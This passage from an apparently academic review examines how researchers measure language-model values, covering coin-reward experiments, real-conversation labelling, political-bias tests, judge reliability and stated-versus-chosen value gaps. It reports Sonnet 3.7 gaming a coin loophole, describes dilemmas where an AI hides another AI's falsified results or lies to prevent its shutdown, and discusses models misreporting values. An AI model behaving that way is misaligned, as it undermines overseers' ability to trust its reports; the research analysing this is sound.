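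Coins changed this a great deal for Sonnet 4. Tagliabue and Dung still see a strong preference in its remaining 25 to 28 per cent, because a tenfold price difference should have driven the figure close to zero. That seems too generous, since the coins had no use outside the rooms and the models rarely ran short of them. In the eight sessions with a recorded balance, Opus 4 finished with at least 128 of its 200 coins, although it sometimes acted as if it had run out. The percentages also include the first four letters, which the model read before the coins mattered. Sonnet 4 read only about ten letters per session when coins were offered as a reward, and it usually started in its favourite room, so much of its apparent preference could date from before the rewards began.

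The reward scheme also had a loophole, because the model earned coins for entering a room whether or not it read anything there. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, which takes more than 50 entries even at the highest rate, but it read only about six letters in the highest-paying room. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that such a model may have been just choosing between larger and smaller payments, rather than weighing coins against content.

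They reply that pure coin-seeking should have looked the same in every model, but the models behaved differently. Opus 4 read slightly more letters in its favourite room than in the best-paid one, and in one session it stopped in the hallway and wrote that it had to resist the temptation to accumulate coins. These differences suggest that coins were not all that mattered to Opus 4. They are weaker evidence about the other two models, which may have differed only in how quickly they found the loophole and how much they wrote about it.

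Tagliabue and Dung suggest tying the coins to a single behaviour in future. Paying for each letter would close the loophole. The coins would also be a more meaningful price if a model could spend them on something it has already chosen freely, such as more letters of its favourite kind.

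## Values read from open-ended answers and real conversations

People mostly ask assistants for prose, which can convey an evaluative stance even though it contains no choice between A and B for a researcher to count. In *The Language of Evaluation* (2005), the linguists James Martin and Peter White distinguish inscribed attitudes, which the wording itself expresses (as in "a wasteful scheme"), from invoked attitudes, which the text leads readers towards only by supplying facts.

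For example, a local newspaper could print either of these reports:

- The council opened a cycle lane on Mill Road in March. Two shops on the road closed in May. Daily bicycle trips have risen from 300 to 700.
- Daily bicycle trips on Mill Road have risen from 300 to 700. Injuries have fallen by half. The council opened a cycle lane there in March.

All of these sentences could be true at once. The first report mentions the closures right after the lane, so readers will tend to blame the lane for them. The second leaves out the shops and starts with two pieces of good news, which the lane seems to explain. A search for words such as "success" or "failure" would find nothing in either.

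Invoked attitude depends on the reader as well as the text, since a driver who resents the lane may take the rise in bicycle trips as bad news. Omissions are also hard to detect, because someone who sees only the first report can't tell that injuries fell. Claude Fable 5's summaries for the user with a job offer each looked reasonable alone, and their lean became clear only when the researchers compared them.

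### Labelling real conversations

Huang and colleagues looked for values in ordinary use of Claude, whether or not Claude had put them into words. Their procedure had six steps:

1. Take a random sample of 700,000 conversations from 18 to 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers in 91 per cent of them.
2. Have a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rate how much subjective judgment each request needs. Asking for the capital of France needs none. Asking whether a move to a rural homestead would bring more happiness than a tech job needs a great deal. The researchers kept the upper two of four levels, which left 308,210 conversations.
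3. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet name the values in the assistant's answers, in one to four words each. Its prompt mentioned user values that the assistant endorsed, considerations that it introduced itself, and values implied by the way it framed choices or redirected requests.
4. Have the same model list the values that the user stated, and classify the assistant's response to them on a range from strong support to strong resistance.
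5. Group the labels. There were 3,307 different values, which a clustering program sorted into 266 groups, then 26, then five. The researchers corrected the names by hand.
6. Test which values go with which tasks and which user values.

To protect privacy, nobody read the sampled conversations. The researchers worked only with totals, so they could usually relate just two features at a time, such as values and tasks.

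For the last step, they compared each count with the count that chance would produce. Let O be the number of times that a value appears with a task. The expected number, E, is the value's total multiplied by the task's total, divided by the total of all counts. If p and q are the shares of all counts that belong to the value and to the task, the adjusted residual is

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p) × (1 − q))

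If the value and the task are unrelated, r falls between −2 and 2 about 95 per cent of the time. A threshold of 2 would produce many false alarms across the 3,307 values the researchers compared, so they required a residual of at least 4.33.

The table works through an invented set of 1,000 labels, 100 of them from conversations about relationships.

| Value | Observed in relationship advice | Expected | Observed in other tasks | Residual for relationship advice |
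|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy boundaries | 20 | 4 | 20 | 8.6 |
| Helpfulness | 30 | 25 | 220 | 1.2 |
| All other values | 50 | 71 | 660 | −4.9 |

"Helpfulness" is the more common label in relationship advice, but "healthy boundaries" is far more distinctive of it. In the real data, "healthy boundaries" stood out in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of the ethics of technology.

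A residual also grows with the amount of data. Ten times as many labels in the same proportions would multiply every residual by √10, raising the one for "helpfulness" from 1.2 to 3.8, although the link would be no stronger. Huang and colleagues describe the association between "historical accuracy" and controversial history (24.55) as stronger than that between "creative collaboration" and science fiction (20.73), but the difference could arise just from having more data on the first pair. Residuals are useful for deciding whether an association exists, but the ratio of observed to expected counts is a better guide to its strength. As the researchers note, such ratios become unstable when counts are small.

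### Frequent values and values that prevail

The judge model found "helpfulness" in 23.4 per cent of the subjective conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9 per cent, while three quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04 per cent of the time.

These frequencies are not a ranking of Claude's values, because a label can reflect what the user asked for. Huang and colleagues illustrate their method with some public conversations between users and OpenAI's models. In one, a user asks for a shorter, clear product title for an artificial pudding, and the assistant supplies it. The judge's labels were "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence". Almost any adequate answer to that request would have received them.

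Human reviewers noticed a similar problem with text that users ask Claude to write. If a user requests a prayer, "religious devotion" guides Claude's wording, but this is very weak evidence that Claude values religious devotion. Agreeing to write the prayer shows only that Claude doesn't object strongly enough to refuse.

How often an assistant expresses a value is also different from how much priority it gives that value. An assistant that mostly writes marketing copy will seldom have occasion to prevent harm, but it might still put harm prevention ahead of helpfulness whenever the two conflict. Conflicts are therefore more informative about priorities than routine requests are. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2 per cent of the conversations and mildly supported them in 14.5 per cent. It strongly resisted them in 3.0 per cent, a category that includes refusals. In those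 conversations, users were disproportionately likely to express values such as "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism", and Claude was disproportionately likely to express "ethical boundaries".

When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed one of the same values about 20 per cent of the time. When it strongly resisted them, it did so only 1.2 per cent of the time. A shared value is weak evidence of Claude's own values, because Claude might have expressed a different one to someone else. A value it expresses against the user's wishes is better evidence, although a narrow rule about forbidden topics could produce the same resistance.

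The rate of resistance depends on what users ask for as well as on the model. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted in 9.5 per cent of its conversations, about three times the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but people used Opus for different work. In creative writing, Opus strongly resisted in 7.9 per cent of conversations, compared with 9.4 per cent in the main sample, which was mostly 3.5 Sonnet. In software development, the rate was below 1 per cent in both. Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus is more "values-laden" even within the same task. Its higher rate of strong support in creative writing supports this conclusion, but its resistance rates in these two tasks don't.

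The researchers also ran a version of the labelling prompt that counted only values Claude had stated outright. Claude volunteers these remarks, so they differ from stated preferences. "Helpfulness" fell from 23.4 to 2.5 per cent, and "professionalism" from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. Part of the fall comes from the prompt's instruction to ignore ordinary politeness and professionalism. "Intellectual honesty" was among the most frequently stated values, at 2.6 per cent.

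Claude was more likely to state a value when it resisted or reframed what the user wanted. Its stated values therefore reveal more about its disagreements with users than about the values behind its routine advice.

### Newer models and other languages

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* extended the work to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The researchers sampled 309,815 subjective conversations, split evenly across the three models and across 20 languages. The Decoder dates the conversations to two weeks in May 2026. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339, had Claude mark each one as present or absent in each conversation, and used a statistical program to look for values that tend to appear together.

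The result was four axes, each with a group of values at either end:

- deference or caution
- warmth or rigour
- depth or brevity
- candour or execution, where execution means a polished and confident answer

Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and deference, and Opus 4.7 towards caution and depth. These differences are statistically clear but small. On the first axis, the two models' averages are 0.38 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of about 1, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 will be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61 per cent of the time. The four axes together capture only 15 per cent of the variation in expressed values.

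Anthropic adjusted the comparison for each conversation's task, topic and user values, so it is much more informative than the earlier study's raw comparison of Opus and Sonnet. The profiles also match what users and staff had said about the models, such as users' comments that Opus 4.7 hedges more.

Claude's answers were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Someone who asks about a business plan in Hindi could come away with a different idea of how good it is than someone who asks about the same plan in Russian. It is less clear whether this reflects different values, because polite phrases were among the marks of warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and a phrase that sounds warm in English translation may just be good manners in the original. Native speakers could help settle this by rating a sample of the answers.

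### Political slant in designed prompts

Researchers who study real conversations can't choose what users ask, but with designed prompts they can give every model the same request. Politics is an obvious subject for such tests, and a commercially sensitive one. Anthropic published its own test in November 2025, while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI had published its test a month earlier. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

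- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing a political question without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 per cent. Bias usually appeared as personal opinions, one-sided coverage or amplification, and seldom as refusals. One-sided coverage includes invoked attitude, since an answer can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the other side.

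Charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones. The questions aren't mirror images, so this may not reflect a political asymmetry in the models. On immigration, the liberal question is why the country is funding "racist border militarization" while children die, and the conservative question is why it doesn't use the military against an invasion. The first calls for an explanation of an existing policy while the second proposes a new one, and the answers could differ for that reason alone.

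OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is a poor guide to bias in political answers, because the total includes recipes and computer code. If 1 per cent of responses were political, an overall rate of 0.01 per cent would mean that one in every 100 political answers was biased. The test also leaves out web search, where an assistant's choice of sources could favour one side.

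*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) used pairs of requests that mirror each other more closely. For example, a model might have to write persuasively for the Democrats' healthcare policy in one conversation and for the Republicans' in another. The test had 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

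Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 Maverick (66). Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views most often, in 46 per cent of responses. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35 per cent. Anthropic originally published that figure as 28 per cent and later corrected it. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9 per cent.

The comparison was uneven because the Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' standing instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic's instructions ask for even-handedness, and the company found that such instructions can make an appreciable difference. The scores therefore describe the products as configured for the test, and a low score may reflect missing instructions as much as the model's values.

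A model can pass Anthropic's test and still favour one side of an issue. For example, it might write equally good essays for and against AI regulation when told which side to take, but criticise regulation whenever a user asks for an essay on the subject and leaves the choice of side to the model.

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested requests of this kind. They began with 1.77 million opening messages from real conversations and used language models and human annotators to pick out political topics and requests for help with writing. This gave them 212 issues and 3,916 templates with a placeholder for the issue. The annotators kept the users' spelling, including errors such as "poeem". Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, so combining the issues, wordings and templates gives 2,490,576 prompts (212 × 3 × 3,916).

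In late 2024, the researchers used 1,000 of the templates and collected five responses to each prompt from each of eight models. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, rated every response, including its own, on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", or marked it as a refusal. The ratings depend on which aspects of an issue a response highlights, so a response can count as favourable without any words of praise.

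With neutral wording, every model took the same position in at least half of its responses on more than 70 per cent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212. Its usual position was neutral on 69 of these, favourable on 67 and unfavourable on 44. Some of the unfavourable positions are welcome, since the issues include domestic violence and white supremacy. But only 25 issues concern crime or hateful ideology, so at least 86 of the 111 favourable or unfavourable positions need another explanation. This method may also undercount leanings, because a model whose responses were 40 per cent "only pro" and 40 per cent "mostly pro" would have no majority position, although it plainly favours one side.

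Röttger and colleagues could steer the models towards any position on most issues, but strong default positions were harder to shift and are therefore better evidence of a value. The models also had very similar leanings, so these more likely come from something the companies have in common, such as similar training text, than from a deliberate choice by any one company.

### How reliable are the judges?

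All of these results depend on judge models. For *Values in the Wild*, six people checked the judge's work on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The judge's accuracy for Claude's values was 98.8 per cent, equivalent to one error in 80. The reviewers saw the labels and the judge's reasoning, thought of values they would have named, and decided whether the labels covered those values without going beyond what the text supported. This is a much easier test than matching labels that a person had written independently. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the reviewers agreed with one another.

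The judge was 90 per cent accurate in classifying the type of response, such as support or resistance. An error rate this high matters most for rare categories. If the judge wrongly put 1 per cent of the other conversations under strong resistance, about a third of the 3.0 per cent in that category would be mistakes.

A judge from another company guards against some kinds of favouritism. In Anthropic's political test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85 per cent of the time. Some of this agreement may be due to chance, since two graders who each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement also does not establish accuracy, because two models trained on similar text could miss the same subtle slant. The lower figure for people may reflect honest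 political disagreement about what is even-handed.

The judges disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5, one of the judges, sometimes passed a pair of responses in which one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's score therefore depends partly on whether an evasive answer counts as uneven treatment.

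Röttger and colleagues did the most convincing check. Two of them labelled 500 responses, disagreeing on only 14, and they compared 13 candidate judges with these human labels. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.77 on a measure that combines missed and false detections, where 1 is perfect. Its score rose to 0.88 when the researchers merged the labels "only" and "mostly", and it almost never confused a favourable response with an unfavourable one. People seem to agree much more easily on whether an essay supports capitalism than on whether two essays are equally good, so the first judgment is probably safer to leave to a model.

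Researchers could test judges on invoked attitude more directly by writing texts with a known slant, such as the two reports about Mill Road. A judge that rates both as neutral will also miss slant of this kind in a model's answers. It may do better if it is given a list of the relevant facts and only has to check which ones each text includes.

### What counts as neutral

Calling a text slanted implies that another version would be neutral, but every version reflects a judgment about which facts matter, because none can include them all. Both reports about Mill Road would be more balanced if they included the closures and the injuries, but a shopkeeper might also want to know what the lane cost, and a cyclist might want to know how air pollution changed.

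OpenAI wrote reference answers to represent its standard of objectivity, and even these didn't score zero on its own test. The company attributes this to a strict scoring guide, but it also means that an answer with a small score may be acceptable. Anthropic compares two responses with each other, so it doesn't need a reference answer. Equal treatment is a reasonable aim when both sides have a case, but when the evidence clearly favours one side, equally persuasive essays would make the weaker case look stronger than it is.

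Public opinion is another possible baseline. Röttger and colleagues compared the models with US voters on 20 issues and found them much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. This usefully describes whose views the texts resemble, but it doesn't establish that a model halfway between the parties would be neutral, since the halfway point shifts from one election to the next and would be different in another country, such as France.

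Researchers can also ask readers to rate the slant of a model's answers. According to Harrison (2025), the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models' answers on contentious topics. This agreement is more persuasive than a complaint from one side. But readers can't notice when an answer leaves out a fact they have never heard of, so their ratings are likely to miss some omissions.

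The lack of an agreed baseline is a bigger problem for deciding whether a model is biased than for deciding whether it has a value. As with utility scores, differences can be measured without a natural zero. If a model consistently writes more favourably about one policy than another, researchers can investigate whether a belief or a value explains the difference without first agreeing on what counts as neutral.

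### Short answers and long ones

A value that guides a model in general should show up in both its quick choices and its longer writing. Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested this on five families of small open models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a list of the values behind each action. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. The values for disclosing it include honesty and courage, and those against include privacy and independence.

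For the short answers, the models picked an action in each dilemma. Nair and Wang then scored the values with TrueSkill, a rating system for team games, treating each dilemma as a match between two teams of values. If teams that include honesty keep winning as the other values on the team change, honesty's score rises above theirs.

For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma, starting with those that reflected their most preferred values. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument. Each value's position was how far into the list it first appeared, so a value that first came up in the second of ten arguments had a position of 0.2. The researchers averaged these positions across dilemmas and reversed the sign, so that values mentioned earlier got higher scores.

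The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated. Scores from lists of 5 arguments also matched those from longer lists poorly, while lists of 10 and 20 agreed better with each other. Training the models to be assistants modestly improved consistency between short and long answers. Value scores from long answers to survey questions on subjects such as crime and automation were less stable than those for everyday dilemmas.

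This is a strong reason not to use quick choices to predict what a model will emphasise in an essay, but the correlation could be weak for several reasons other than unstable values. One is noise in the measurements. If each measure had a correlation of only 0.5 with a repeat of itself, two measures of the same preferences would be expected to correlate at about 0.5. Nair and Wang repeated the long answers ten times and found that one family of models, OLMo, was inconsistent across repeats, which probably explains some of its poor results. All the models also had fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger ones may be more consistent.

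Ordering arguments also differs from choosing an action, because it requires a model to report which values it prefers rather than reach a verdict. A person could decide that Emma should tell the truth and still begin with her right to privacy, because it is the most obvious objection. A closer comparison would be to ask the model for ordinary advice, without telling it how to order the arguments, and check whether the advice favours the action it picked in its short answer.

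The length and detail of an argument can also mislead. Nair and Wang found that arguments for values that ranked low in the short answers tended to be more specific, sometimes because the models added objections. For example, Qwen argued for avoiding conflict in a friendship, then explained how this could erode respect and trust. A researcher who took the extra detail as a sign of support would get the model's preference backwards.

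## Comparing what models say they value with what they choose

Asking a model what it values takes much less work than collecting thousands of its choices or reading its essays. To find out how far to trust the answers, researchers measure the same values in two ways. They ask general questions, such as whether honesty matters more than privacy, and rank the values by the model's stated preferences. Then they describe situations in which the values conflict and rank them again by what the model picks.

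### Comparing two rankings

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose that a model's statements and choices put five values in these orders:

| Value | Stated rank | Rank from choices | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Care | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Fairness | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Creativity | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

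The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values. The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ is 1 − 84/120, or 0.3. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average.

Squaring weights large mismatches heavily, and privacy alone contributes 9 of the 14. Short rankings can also easily match by chance. Shuffling five values at random gives a correlation of 0.3 or more about a third of the time. With 16 values, the correlation between unrelated rankings is between roughly −0.5 and 0.5 in 95 per cent of cases.

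### Dilemmas with labelled values

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang et al., 2025) draws 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity, from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. Its method, LitmusValues, ranks these values by a model's choices in AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 scenarios. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the scenarios by expanding yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model would lie to keep another AI from being shut off. In one scenario, an AI that monitors research discovers that another AI is overstating how well a medicine works. It can report this or help hide it so that terminally ill children keep getting the medicine.

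Claude 3.5 Sonnet also labelled the values behind each action. Reporting the truth counts for truthfulness, and hiding it counts for collaboration and protection. Each time a model picks an action, this counts as a win for the values behind it over the values behind the other action, and these wins and losses give each value an Elo score. Human annotators checked 150 of the dilemmas and rated how well each value supported its action, with an average of 4.25 out of 5.

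To collect stated preferences, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between the names of two values. They asked about every pair in both orders and with five wordings, for 1,200 questions in total.

The correlation between the stated and choice-based rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both numbers are within the range that unrelated rankings would produce, so they suggest that the stated rankings are a poor guide to the models' choices, but not that the two rankings are opposites. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked but first in their choices, which alone lowers each correlation by about 0.25 (6 × 13² / 4,080).

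The labels may exaggerate how much the models value privacy. In another dilemma, an AI that grades creative writing finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay, but its instructions cover only technique. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 reported the essay to people, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. Chiu and colleagues treat this as a conflict between care and privacy, so they would count a model's silence as favoring privacy even if the model kept quiet only because its instructions were narrow.

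Choices were more consistent than statements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.762 for its choices and 0.550 for its statements, and GPT-4o scored 0.692 for its choices and 0.629 for its statements. But the researchers compared choices across five settings and statements across five wordings, so the scores don't measure quite the same thing.

The rankings from choices also correlated somewhat with safety on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, such as for help with cybercrime or biological weapons. A higher score means a safer model. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy higher in the dilemmas tended to be safer on HarmBench (correlation 0.51), as did those that ranked truthfulness higher (0.43). Models that ranked care higher tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 correlations were statistically significant, when chance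 alone would produce about one. But many of the models belong to the same families, so the 28 results aren't independent. Chiu and colleagues had stated rankings for only two models, which is too few to tell whether statements would have predicted HarmBench scores equally well.

### General principles and particular cases

Gu and colleagues measured the gap with probabilities instead of ranks. They wrote 23 general questions, asked each in ten paraphrases, and counted how often a model endorsed a principle. Then they counted how often its choices in related scenarios followed the same principle. If these two proportions are p and q, the simplest measure of the gap is the difference between them. The researchers also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the first set of proportions predicts the second:

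D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If a model endorses a principle 90 per cent of the time and follows it 50 per cent of the time, the divergence, D, is 0.51. If the proportions are 70 and 30 per cent, the difference is still 40 points, but D is 0.34. D is larger in the first case because the model's answers about the general principle were more consistent.

The average difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The average divergence was much higher for GPT-4.1, at 0.697 compared with 0.424 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues conclude that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply, but the divergence can't show this, because it is calculated from the same two proportions as the difference. The averages also depend on how the researchers handled extreme cases. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 has the maximum difference of 1, for which the divergence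 formula gives infinity, but the reported divergence is 2.514.

Some of the gaps may not be contradictions. GPT-4.1 said that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians. It refused to swerve when doing so would hit two people. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a departure from the model's stated principle, which they take to be utilitarian, but the model had never said it would sacrifice two. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. The answer is a belief about people, so it can't conflict with the model's own preferences.

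Comparing the scenarios with each other is more informative. GPT-4.1 chose the better-looking of two partners when the prompt cast it as a man called Peter, but the one who earned more when the prompt cast it as a woman called Kate. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility. The researcher Lydia Nottingham objects to prompts that give a model a human name and salary, and the model may only have been guessing what Kate would do. Even so, gender influenced the answer, and the explanation did not mention it.

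Wang and colleagues object that the car case is only a story, but that objection also applies to AIRiskDilemmas, since no children depend on the monitoring AI's answer. Part of this dispute comes from combining the distinction between general principles and particular cases with the distinction between hypothetical and actual choices. A model could apply its principles faithfully to every described case and still abandon them when it has to act.

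Researchers could test the two distinctions separately. They could ask a model whether honesty or kindness matters more in feedback to beginners, then describe a bad poem and ask which of two kinds of review it would write. They could then supply the poem and require the model to choose a kind of review and write it. If the model usually writes the kind of review it said it would, a described case is a good substitute for a carried-out choice, at least for this sort of conflict. If it doesn't, gaps measured with described cases may be poor evidence of what the model does. Researchers can't run this test with car crashes, but it would suit many everyday conflicts. An option to decline both tasks, as in *Social Priors*, would also show whether the model was willing to write either review.

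### How the score changes the size of the gap

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) introduced ValueActionLens, a method that covers 56 values in 132 settings, such as work in India or religion in the United States. A model first rated its agreement with a value in a given setting. It then chose, in the same setting, between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. The researchers averaged the answers over eight wordings and reduced each average to "agree" or "disagree".

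They report substantial gaps, with alignment rates of 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But only 14 to 19 per cent of the answers were mismatched, depending on the model. The alignment rate looks so low because it is an F1 score, which leaves out every case where the model accepts the value both times:

F1 = 2 × (rejected both times) / (2 × (rejected both times) + mismatches)

This leaves out most of the matches, because 70 to 80 per cent of the responses were "agree". The table reconstructs the results for two models. The mismatch counts are the published ones, and the other counts are estimates from the F1 scores.

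| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the value both times | about 5,510 | about 5,820 |
| Rejects the value both times | about 740 | about 150 |
| States agreement, picks the action against | 415 | 36 |
| States disagreement, picks the action for | 729 | 1,385 |
| Matching answers | 85% | 81% |
| Matches expected if the answers were unrelated | 71% | 78% |

GPT-4o-mini's statements do help predict its choices. GPT-3.5 Turbo's statements match its choices almost as often, but mainly because it chose the action that expressed the value about 97 per cent of the time, whatever it had stated. Its statements predict its choices barely better than chance. Neither the F1 score nor the share of matches makes this clear, so studies should report the counts for all four combinations of statement and choice.

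The result also depends on how the actions are labelled. When the context was work in India, one model disagreed with "social power", then chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and hold people to deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as a mismatch, because the action's label describes it as control and dominance. A person who dislikes dominating others could still run a team that way.

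### Letting a model stay neutral

The format of a test can also change which values a model favors. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu et al., 2025) introduced ConflictScope, which generates scenarios in which two values conflict. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) reports that the models in that study shifted from "protective" to "personal" values when they no longer had to choose between two options. For example, a model might pick "urge the user to see a doctor first" when given two options, but help with the user's own plan when it writes a reply freely. Both tests measure choices, so two rankings of a model's values can disagree even when neither comes from a self-report.

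Mahajan and colleagues studied how answer format affects the gap between what models say they value and what they choose. They gave 24 models the 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas from LitmusValues, and varied whether a model could answer that the two options were equal or that the choice depended on the situation. They left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

| Question about values | Dilemma | Correlation between the rankings |
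|---|---|---|
| Must pick a value | Must pick an action | Varies widely between models |
| May stay neutral | Must pick an action | Much higher |
| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers to the questions about values raised the correlation between its stated values and its choices from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This is probably because questions that force a choice produce a complete ranking even if the model has no view about most of the values. The neutral option removes the arbitrary answers and leaves the stronger preferences.

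The new questions also ask which value should take priority when two conflict, while some of the original ones ask which is more important. If the comparison used the original wording, part of the rise may come from the new wording.

The fall in the third arrangement is easy to misread because some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma. If a model takes a side in only 5 per cent of 3,000 dilemmas, its ranking rests on 150 choices, which may be unusual cases. A model that answers "it depends" to questions about both values and dilemmas is also consistent, but the correlation doesn't measure this. There is a reason to require an answer in the dilemmas that doesn't apply to general questions about privacy and truthfulness. A monitoring AI either reports the false results or doesn't, and staying neutral may amount to not reporting them.

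These results make the earlier gap sizes hard to interpret. The correlations of −0.115 and −0.318 come from forced answers for both stated values and choices, so they combine any real gap with the effect of arbitrary answers. Gu and colleagues also asked forced questions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet still gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general ones, so they left it out of the comparison, even though it did choose in specific scenarios. Researchers can only compare gap sizes between models if they also report how often each model declines to choose when allowed to.

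### Giving a model its own ranking

If a model sincerely endorses a ranking of values but overlooks it in complicated situations, a reminder should bring its choices closer to that ranking. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking into its standing instructions and told it to favor the higher-ranked value in every conflict. The choices of a few models, such as Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, then matched their stated rankings modestly better. Many models' choices, including those of all the Claude models, matched less well than before.

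ConflictScope had better results with shorter lists. Nottingham quotes an overall improvement of 14 per cent in how well models followed a target ranking. Mahajan and colleagues put the improvement at about 23 per cent for a set of three values and 4 per cent for a set of six. Following a list of 16 values is much harder, because a model has to work out which values support each action before it can compare their ranks.

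The failure also raises doubts about the measurement. A model that follows its instructions but disagrees with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about which values an action expresses will appear to ignore the ranking it was given. If the method can't detect a ranking that a model was told to follow, it may also miss one that the model follows without instructions.

Models can usually pick the action that matches a named value. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had two language models write possible actions for dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit. Each question offered four of these actions, each meant to express a different value. When the researchers named a value and asked for the matching action, four models picked it 88.7 per cent of the time on average. Accuracy fell slightly when the prompt instead told the models to act as someone who held the value, by 3.9 percentage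 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results make it less likely that models don't understand the words in their rankings.

### Insincerity, context or error

The most alarming explanation for a gap between statements and choices is that models misreport their values. Chiu and colleagues prefer choices to statements partly because a capable model could misrepresent itself. If models were trying to look good, their statements should be more flattering than their choices, and sometimes they are. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found that models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended impulsive actions to users. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked privacy, a respectable value, much lower in their statements than in their choices, which would not obviously make them look better. Even a flattering statement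 may not be a lie, because training could teach a model to describe itself as careful without making its advice careful. Statements that changed with the audience while choices stayed the same would be better evidence of insincerity.

A model's values may also depend on context. A doctor can sincerely rank honesty above kindness and still soften the truth for a dying patient. In the LitmusValues dilemmas, justice ranked 6.9 places higher on average when it concerned people than when it concerned other AIs, while communication ranked 6.3 places lower. A single ranking can't describe both patterns, and "it depends" would be an accurate answer to many of the questions. Differences between fields probably matter less, since the choices were fairly consistent across the five settings. More specific questions may help. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues,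 2026) found that questions about a particular task predicted behaviour in the same conversation much better than questions about broad personality traits.

Measurement error can be random or systematic. Random error shrinks a correlation by a predictable amount:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

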